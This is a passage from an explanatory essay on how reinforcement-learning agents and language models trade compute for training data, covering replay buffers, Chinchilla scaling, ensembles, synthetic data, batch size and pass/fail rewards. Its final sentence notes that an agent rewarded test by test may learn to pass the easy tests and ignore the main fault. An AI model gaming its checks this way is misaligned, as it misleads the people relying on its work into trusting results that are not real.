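|---|---|---|
| Stream-Q (a Stream-X agent) | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Stream-Q with prediction | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| QRC(λ) with prediction | 0.62 | 0.80 |

With prediction, QRC(λ) scored higher after 40 million frames than plain Stream-Q did after 100 million. Prediction requires the agent to hold five states at a time, but this small memory doesn't explain the improvement, since a streaming version of DQN scored 0.12 on its own, 0.13 with a five-step replay buffer and 0.22 with prediction. The agents that predicted took longer to compute each step, so they saved samples by using more compute.

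Designers can also shrink the buffer instead of removing it. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) matched a full buffer with 10 to 50 times less storage in a pinball game and 12 Atari games. Keeping a scattered selection of old steps can fail badly, because an agent estimates the value of one situation partly from the value of the next. If no stored step starts from that next situation, the estimate of its value never gets corrected. Panahi and colleagues instead store a chain of longer jumps, each starting where the previous one ended, and add up the rewards along each jump. Much of a standard buffer's memory therefore seems redundant in these games.

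### When old experience gets in the way

A large buffer can also hurt an agent's performance when conditions change. Elsayed and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. SAC learned well at first, but its performance collapsed after the first switch and stayed low. The streaming agent recovered after every switch, and each time it returned to a floor, it did at least as well as on its previous visit. Old data in the buffer can explain at most part of SAC's failure. Right after a switch, nearly all of its million stored steps came from the other floor, but the buffer refilled with new experience within a million steps, and smaller buffers didn't solve the problem.

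In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target, then disabled one leg and let it learn for another 1.5 million steps. Without further learning, the damaged robot succeeded in 6% of trials. The best streaming agent's success rate peaked at 97% and averaged 75% over the adaptation period. The better of two versions of PPO peaked at 49% and averaged 16%.

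PPO keeps no replay buffer, so this experiment compares single-step updates with batch updates and doesn't compare small memories with large ones. The optimizer also made a big difference. A streaming agent that used Adam, as PPO did, peaked at only 19%. Streaming was less successful at handling objects. In a cube-pushing task with a moving target, the best agent peaked at 78% but averaged only 23% because its performance fell after the peak.

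There is less evidence from physical robots. Elsayed and colleagues had a four-legged robot learn to face a given direction in a busy laboratory. Its error was still noticeable after six hours and had nearly disappeared after ten. They did not run an agent with a replay buffer on the same task, so the experiment shows that streaming can work on a real robot, but not how many more or fewer samples it needs than replay.

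### How far the worst case applies

Parity is unusually hard because partial knowledge barely helps. A learner that knows 50 of the 100 bits can still predict almost nothing, since nearly every sample also depends on bits it doesn't know. In most natural tasks, partial knowledge helps immediately. A robot that can stay upright but not steer already falls less often, and it can build on that skill without storing the experience it learned from. Memory limits also matter little for the drifting quantity described earlier, where ten bits do almost as well as an unlimited amount.

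Raz's learner also has to accept whatever samples arrive. If it could choose the positions, it could ask about one bit at a time and learn the whole secret from 100 samples, with little more than 100 bits of memory. An agent that chooses its actions can sometimes do the same, but one that only watches a stream of data cannot. For example, a software-repair agent can change one line and run the test again.

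The theorem can still matter if natural rules are simple, because a short rule can be hard to learn with little memory if its clues make sense only in combination. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* reports that the memory requirement also holds for some sparse secrets. Researchers have proved related limits for decision trees, though *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* notes that the exact amount of memory needed to learn them is still unknown.

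For natural tasks, nobody has a comparable proof of how many samples an agent needs with a given amount of memory. Experiments can only measure how well existing algorithms perform. For example, the failure of streaming agents looked like a basic limit until researchers found a better way to update them. If an agent with little memory learns slowly, its designer should test other update rules before concluding that it needs a larger buffer.

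## How much training data can extra compute replace?

In experiments with small language models, researchers used extra compute to cut the text needed for a given result by a factor of about 4 to 13. These savings took thousands of times the usual compute, and the experiments used far less text than today's leading models are trained on. Researchers can also use compute to generate new training data, which works best when a computer can check the results.

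The question matters because the supply of text grows much more slowly than compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. A developer who quadruples training compute would normally double both the size of the model and the amount of text, so at these rates demand for text doubles every year. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that by 2026 the largest models would be training on as much text as people have written and made public.

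### What an infinitely large model would save

Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e³, or about 20, equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

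loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that had used the same compute on a quarter of the text.

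The law also gives the amount of data that a larger model can save:

1. Training compute is about 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger therefore has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens.
2. The larger model reduces the size term by about α percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about β percent. At the best split of the budget these changes cancel out, so α × size term = β × data term.
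3. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they equal (1 + β/α) times the data term.
4. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a data term (1 + β/α) times as large. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β,

data saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, the model needs 7.1 times less data. In both cases, the saving doesn't depend on how much data the developer starts with.

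The next table uses the corrected exponents to show how much training data finite models would save. Each model reaches the same loss as the compute-optimal one.

| Size of model | Data saving | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 1× | 1× |
| 10 times larger | 3.5× | 2.9× |
| 100 times larger | 5.3× | 19× |
| 1,000 times larger | 6.3× | 160× |
| Infinite | 7.1× | Infinite |

A developer can cut the data needed by more than two thirds by using about three times the compute. After that, even huge increases in compute save little more data. If demand for text doubles every year, a sevenfold saving covers about three years of growth. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on how much data AI needs, points out that a saving of this size is far too small to explain the gap between language models and human learners.

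The calculation assumes that the model reads each token only once and that the training method doesn't improve. It also applies the formula to models much larger than those used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the law's recommended split of a budget between size and data is robust. Its predictions of the loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that these predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models widens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fit poorly for five models with very few tokens per parameter, and the infinite-model calculation pushes that ratio toward zero.

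The formula also adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra text helps small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with 100 to 400 million tokens and found that extra text helped larger models more, which means that extra parameters helped less when text was scarcer. The formula may therefore overstate how much data a very large model can save.

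### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of text can train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text loses its value. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

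They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing D with the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of passes. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value and was about 15 in the experiments.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
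|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 64 | 15.8 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text, but the benefit of each further pass falls quickly after about 16. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that the result for four passes applies to the models and data in that study.

Repeating data also makes a larger model worthwhile. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as the best single-pass training run. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute.

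The formula leaves out overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Under the formula, another pass over the data can never do harm. In practice, the loss on new text eventually rises, as the team saw in some of its runs. The team expected that better regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) could prevent this.

### Training with unlimited compute

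Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, starting with a standard recipe of larger models and more passes over the data. Both changes led to overfitting. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the recipe could reach was 3.75.

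Their first improvement was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so the model has less freedom to memorise accidents of the text. Developers typically set weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models here was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Larger models then did better at every size tested, and their losses followed

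loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, so making it larger still would achieve very little.

The next improvement was to train several models on the same text and average their predictions. The models in such an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text contains many clues to the next token, and a single network tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

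An ensemble works best when each member makes more passes over the data, with less weight decay, than would be best for a single model. Each member then overfits somewhat, but averaging their predictions offsets the mistakes. The table gives the estimated lowest loss for each recipe.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
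| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe.

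Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. To reduce this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from the output of a larger teacher. The teacher was an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models with a loss of 3.32. The student, a new 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mixture of the original data and text generated by the teacher. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size trained in the usual way. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run, so most of the extra compute is used only once, during training.

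The largest saving came from a model that had already been pretrained. Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73-billion-token dataset averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5× data saving, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the single model used the dataset's original training settings. With 4 billion tokens, changing the settings and repeating the text raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens might also have improved with better settings.

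### Would the saving survive at full scale?

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the data saving stayed at about fivefold. They predict from fitted curves that it would persist with more text. But Qwen3-8B, the open model from the earlier example, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as many as the largest test used.

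Compute is the more obvious obstacle. Each of the five models in the ensemble had seven parameters per token of training text. If each was trained for 16 passes over the text, as the tuning rule implies, training all five took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 11,000 times the compute needed to train a compute-optimal model on 200 million tokens once. With the same ratios, compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so 36 trillion tokens would require about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This would be nearly 9,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and over 20 times the largest run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. Developers with that much text could use a version of the method that needs less compute, but it would save less data.

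The method is more practical for developers who have little text. Someone working in a language with few written sources, or with the records of a single hospital, could already afford to train a large model with many passes over the data.

### What later experiments found

Later work has confirmed, mostly with small datasets, that compute can replace some data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) added to the Chinchilla law an overfitting penalty that grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. Under the new law, extra compute is best used for more passes at first. Beyond a certain amount of compute, a larger model and fewer passes work better, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured smaller models trained for longer.

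Baron and colleagues found that this recipe still ran into a limit. With 100 million tokens, its loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, then rose with more compute. The recipe used the same training settings for every model, so they tried adjusting the settings to the model size, the amount of text and the number of passes. Their formula increases weight decay by about 58% when the number of passes doubles. These adjustments lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute. With ensembles and ten times the compute, it fell below 3.20. Their experiments support the method for datasets of 25 to 400 million tokens, but they didn't test it on large datasets.

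An open contest called Slowrun has produced larger savings. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss, with no limit on compute. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, started from an ensemble of eight models that each made 32 passes. It already matched the contest's original baseline with about a tenth of the data. They then improved it in three ways:

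- Each training run periodically raises and lowers its learning rate, the size of its weight updates, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. One run therefore supplies many different members for the ensemble.
- Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before. These give probabilities for all possible next tokens, which tell the model more than the single correct token does.
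- A small set of unused text determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average.

With 256 passes in total, this raised the data saving from about 10× to 12×. It matched the original ensemble after 56 passes. Increasing the total to 960 passes raised the saving only to 12.9×, so nearly four times the compute reduced the data needed by about 7%. These figures can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 5.17×, because the contest's baseline uses an ordinary training recipe, whereas Kim and colleagues had already tuned the model size and number of passes in theirs.

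Other researchers changed what the model learns to predict. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, so each pass over a text gives it different tokens to predict. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), repeated training on 100 million tokens reduced the loss of diffusion models by 67% and that of ordinary models by 48%. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, for the equivalent of about 150 passes, and it overtook an ordinary model trained in the same way.

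The advantage appears to come mostly from the random hiding, which makes the text harder to memorise. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that ordinary models can do as well or better with similar random omissions and weight decay. Xu and colleagues also found that ordinary models could match diffusion models when they compared models with 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which are about equal because the diffusion figure is an upper bound. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but did not close the gap. Xu and colleagues compared models only up to 664 million parameters, so larger diffusion models might still have an advantage.

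Xu and colleagues also added random hiding to an ordinary model that already used strong weight decay, which helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Diffusion has no such advantage when text is plentiful. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a compute-optimal diffusion model needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as the Chinchilla law prescribes.

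### Can compute make new data?

A developer can also use compute to generate text and train on it. But if a model learns only from a dataset, the text it writes can contain no more information about the world than the dataset did. The ideal learner described earlier, which considers every possible program, would gain nothing from such text because it would already have used all the information in the original dataset.

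Real models leave much of that information unused, so generated text can help them. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model clearly outperformed the first and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Other researchers have seen models get worse when trained on generated text, but keeping the original data in the mixture avoided this.

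A follow-up by the same group, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model to rewrite 164,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, up to 32 times each. This added about 3.7 billion tokens to the original 200 million. A model trained on both the original pages and the rewrites predicted new web pages as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text. By that point, further rewrites barely helped. Joining all the versions of a page into one long text raised the multiple to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80.

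Counting only the 200 million real tokens overstates these savings. Meta had trained the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge in that data. The researchers argue that this can't explain the whole benefit, partly because stronger student models gained more from the generated text. But they did not train the rewriting model on the same limited data, which would have been the decisive test.

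Generated data can contain new information if something outside the model checks it. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem many times and a computer runs the tests on each attempt. The successful attempts become training data, and the test results add information that the model's original training text did not contain. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning for language models as using compute to search for good data.

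The compute this takes depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model with N parameters writes T tokens per attempt and succeeds with probability p, one correct solution takes on average

2 × N × T / p

floating-point operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, attempts of 10,000 tokens and a success rate of 1%, this is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 16 seconds. If only one attempt in a billion succeeded, a single solution would take about a tenth of the compute used to train Qwen3-8B.

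Human examples are valuable here because they raise p enough to make the search feasible. The essay argues that developers therefore need enormous numbers of them for every skill, and that each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of experts. Its evidence is mostly job advertisements from companies that produce such data, so the number of experts is a rough guess. The demand exists because compute multiplies the value of a few good examples but can do very little for a task at which the model never succeeds.

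### The objection from small worlds

Sutton rejects synthetic data as a way past the limits of human text. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he calls it "a big mistake", because a program that generates data is tiny compared with the world and will get much of it wrong. He gives the example of the interviewer's thoughts, which matter to Sutton in the conversation, though no program could generate accurate data about them. He regards language models as a mixed case for his "bitter lesson" because they made excellent use of growing compute but depend on a finite internet.

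Javed adds that people have to decide which generated data are good, since he could easily write a program that outputs endless data that would make a model worse. He asks who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. A developer would need experts who understood the problem before generating training data for the drone, but would not need them if it learned from its own flights.

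Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that the loss curve shows which data help. The rewriting experiment partly supports her. The researchers chose the proportion of generated text by measuring the loss on real web pages, which a computer could do alone. But people wrote the instructions for the rewriting model and decided that web pages were the right test. As AI systems take over more of this work, Javed's point about engineers will apply less, but Sutton's point about accuracy will still hold, because even a better judge of generated data needs real observations to compare it with.

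How serious that problem is depends on the task. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check answers exactly and generate new problems from the real rules, so a small generator can produce an unlimited supply of correct data. A generator can only approximate conversations, markets and physical machines, so more compute will produce more data with the same errors. The rewritten web pages fall in between. They helped the model learn what the original pages contained, but the benefit levelled off, as expected if the generator added little new information.

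Huang's other counterexample was self-driving cars, which several newer companies train mostly in simulators. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators and repeatedly corrected them after tests on real roads. He does not object to simulated experience, but he wants the agent to learn its own model of the world, practise in it, and correct it whenever it conflicts with real experience. Such an agent would also use compute to make data, but would need a steady supply of real samples to keep that data accurate.

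## When can an agent afford to waste samples?

An agent can waste samples without much harm when a computer can easily produce more of them, or when many copies of the agent will share what it learns. Sample efficiency matters most when each sample takes substantial time to collect and only one agent will use the result.

### Compute wins, but samples have a price too

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Far more compute becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes. Yet most researchers work as if the agent's compute will stay constant, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve the agent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI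 to ASI*, find that compute per dollar has grown at roughly its present rate for six decades.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says the lesson allows sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation. He also sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning. AlphaZero's success without human games made him feel vindicated, but he says it "could have gone either way" because prior knowledge can help.

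The argument concerns the price of computation and leaves the price of samples open. An agent can use extra compute to generate more experience, as AlphaZero did, or to learn more from each piece of experience, as agents with replay buffers do. Both approaches benefit from cheaper chips. To choose between them, a designer has to add up both kinds of cost:

cost = samples × price per sample + FLOP × price per FLOP.

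Suppose learner A needs 10⁸ samples and uses 10⁹ FLOP on each, while learner B needs 10⁶ samples but uses 10¹² FLOP on each. A uses 10¹⁷ FLOP in total and B uses 10¹⁸. In a simulator so fast that generating samples adds almost nothing to these totals, A needs a tenth as much compute as B. On one robot that collects a sample every second, A needs about 3.2 years of practice and B needs about 12 days.

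B uses 9 × 10¹⁷ more FLOP than A and 99 million fewer samples, so the two break even when one sample is worth about 9 billion FLOP. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of the same form, with a weight per sample chosen to reflect the time it takes to produce. The table applies the paper's weights for three robot simulators to A and B. The last row assumes a real robot connected to a computer that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

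| Source of samples | Price of a sample, in FLOP | Total cost of A | Total cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| OpenAI Gym | 5 × 10⁹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| DeepMind Control | 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| One real robot | 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

Isaac Gym runs thousands of simulated robots at once, so each sample takes about a millionth of the resources it takes in DeepMind Control. A needs a tenth of the resources B needs in Isaac Gym, while B needs a hundredth of the resources A needs on the real robot.

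Cheaper compute also affects which learner is best on the robot. Suppose a third learner, C, needs only 10⁵ samples but does 10¹⁵ FLOP on each. It practises for 28 hours, but the computer needs 12 days for the arithmetic, so C is no faster than B. On a computer a hundred times faster, the arithmetic takes less than three hours and C finishes long before B. Where samples are hard to collect, the bitter lesson therefore favours learners that use more compute to need fewer samples.

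### From self-play to two hours of Atari

Board games are the clearest case where wasting samples is worthwhile. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of chips. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. The computer applies the real rules every time, so the experience is easy to generate and exactly matches the real game.

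Complex video games can work the same way. OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five, practised in tens of thousands of copies of the game at once. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) report in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that it used over a million steps of play for each update of its network.

Rybkin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm in Isaac Gym to push an object, testing from one update per 1,024 steps to one per 65,536. In slower simulators, they mostly tested one to eight updates per step. The best number of updates per step thus depends heavily on how fast the simulator runs.

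Researchers have also built Atari agents that need very little experience. BBF, an agent from 2023, reached a human-level average score after 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play. Each agent in the streaming comparison described earlier got about 39 days of play per game, 500 times as much. BBF needs less experience because it uses a large network and makes several updates per decision. An emulator can easily supply 39 days of play, so Atari itself doesn't require this efficiency. Researchers impose the two-hour limit to develop methods for settings where experience is hard to collect.

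### Using more samples to save time

A developer in a hurry can collect samples in parallel, for example by running a hundred robots at once. How much time this saves depends on how the learner uses them. Most learners average the gradients from a group of samples, called a batch, before each update. The average of a small batch is mostly noise, so adding samples makes each update much more useful. The average of a very large batch already points in nearly the right direction, and further samples hardly change it. For a learner that takes the best possible step each time, McCandlish and colleagues derived

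progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size).

In its simplest form, the noise scale is the variance of single-sample gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch size equals the noise scale, each update makes half the progress it could make with unlimited samples.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a relation between S, the number of updates made one after another, and E, the number of samples processed:

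(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1.

Smin is the smallest number of updates needed to reach the target when each update can use unlimited samples, and Emin is the smallest number of samples needed when updates are unlimited. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. For example, if Smin is 10,000 and Emin is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000. A learner that uses this batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples.

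| Batch size | Updates in sequence | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of updates by more than 80% and takes 1.8 times as many samples. Raising it again to 10,000 cuts the remaining updates by only 45% and takes 5.5 times as many samples as a batch size of 1,000. A developer whose samples are free might still choose the larger batch.

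McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands for recognising photographs to millions for Dota 2. They expected complex RL tasks to have especially noisy gradients, partly because the environment is random and partly because the agent can't easily tell which action earned a reward. An agent that learns from noisy rewards needs more samples, but it can also benefit from processing more of them at once.

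Later research has confirmed the tradeoff for language models but found a better way to measure it. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of partly trained models and trained each for another 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this critical batch size rose quickly from near zero during training and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale gave values too low by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction and that models are trained with plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam.

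Because the critical size grows, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues used this method to train the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates. Developers of large models do something similar, though according to *LIBRA* (2026) they still choose the schedule by hand for each model. The paper reports that Meta raised the batch size for Llama 3 from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and that the makers of MiniMax-01 went from 16 million to 128 million.

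The critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that data mattered much more than model size. Longer training runs can therefore use more chips at once, which has helped developers keep their growing stock of chips in use.

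The formula is also too simple for small batches, since it implies that a learner uses data most efficiently when it updates after every sample. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) revises the formula so that the most sample-efficient batch can be larger than one sample. Below that size, a bigger batch saves both samples and updates. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still treats the noise scale as a useful intuition for where the returns from larger batches start to fall, but not as an exact estimate.

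### Using more compute to save samples

Rybkin and colleagues measured the opposite exchange, in which a learner spends more computation on each sample. They studied value-based RL, where the agent learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Such an agent can reuse the steps in its replay buffer, so its designer can raise the replay ratio, the number of updates per new step. The samples needed to reach a fixed score followed

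samples = Dmin × (1 + (k / replay ratio)^a),

where Dmin is the number of samples the agent would need even with unlimited updates. The constant k was 0.45 in DeepMind Control and 4.02 in OpenAI Gym, and a was about 0.7 in both.

The compute needed is about 10 × parameters × batch size × replay ratio × samples. The factor is 10 instead of the usual 6 because each update evaluates the network several times. Smaller batches work better at higher replay ratios, so compute grows more slowly than the number of updates. The table uses the fitted formulas and sets compute at one update per step to 1.

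| Updates per step | Samples, DeepMind Control | Compute, DeepMind Control | Samples, OpenAI Gym | Compute, OpenAI Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.64 | Unlimited | 0.28 | Unlimited |

In OpenAI Gym, an agent can cut its experience by more than half using less than twice the compute, but in DeepMind Control even unlimited updates would save only 36% of the experience. This resembles the limit on how much text a language model could save by being infinitely large. The last row extends the formulas far beyond the ratios that Rybkin and colleagues tested, so it is less certain than the others.

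More updates can also make an agent worse. It may overfit to the contents of its buffer, or gradually lose its plasticity, the ability to learn from new targets. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches counteract the overfitting and smaller steps counteract the loss of plasticity. They could predict good batch and step sizes from the replay ratio. The critical batch size had almost no correlation with the batch size that worked best.

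A designer can also spend the compute on a larger network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied both the width of the network and the number of updates. At equal compute, an agent that put all the extra compute into updates needed on average 1.26 times as much data as one that divided it well between the two, while an agent that put it all into a larger network needed 1.11 times as much. As a starting point, Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging the network and raising the replay ratio slightly. A larger network also lets the computer do more of the work in parallel, whereas extra updates must run one after another.

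Larger networks help partly because these agents estimate the value of one situation from their own predictions about the next. A small network can't keep its predictions for different situations separate, so correcting one may spoil another. Large batches make this worse by fitting the faulty predictions more accurately. Fu and colleagues tested this explanation by training a second network on the predictions of the first. When the first was small, the second generalised poorly even if it was large.

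None of these adjustments reduces the number of samples by anything close to the hundredfold difference between learners A and B. BBF's much larger reduction in samples over older Atari agents required a better algorithm as well as more computation. The fitted formulas describe what a designer can gain by adjusting an existing algorithm, so they don't limit what a new one could achieve. They also come from experiments on simulated bodies controlled by networks of at most a few million parameters, and may not apply to language models.

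### One bit per attempt

Developers often train a language model by letting it attempt a task and rewarding it only if the final answer passes a test. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

bits per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
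|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

A model learns little per attempt from tasks it nearly always fails or nearly always passes. Developers therefore benefit from choosing tasks of moderate difficulty, which become harder to find as the model improves.

The compute for one attempt grows with its length. Generating a token and training on it takes 8N FLOP for a model with N parameters, by the count given earlier. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an attempt of 1,000 tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and an attempt of a million tokens takes a thousand times as much, even without the extra compute for a long context. The reward for either attempt still carries at most one bit. By comparison, a model learning to predict text with a loss of 2 nats receives about 2.9 bits per token, or 2,900 bits from 1,000 tokens.

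This comparison exaggerates RL's weakness, because most of the bits in a text describe details that nobody could predict and the model will never need, while a reward concerns what the developer cares about. Ten bits are enough in principle to pick the best of 1,024 strategies. A model that can already use all of those strategies may therefore improve a lot from a few informative rewards, but one that must learn an unfamiliar skill needs far more information.

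In practice, learning takes many more attempts than the number of bits implies. *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that GRPO, a common method for training language models by RL, has a model make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of 8 has an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 100 has a 63% chance.

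Even a mixed group doesn't show which part of an attempt made the difference. An agent repairing a program might take 200 actions, only three of which mattered, but the simplest method gives all 200 the same credit. More detailed feedback helps. If a developer reports the results of 20 tests separately, a single attempt can return up to 20 bits of information, although the agent may learn to pass the easy tests and ignore the main fault.

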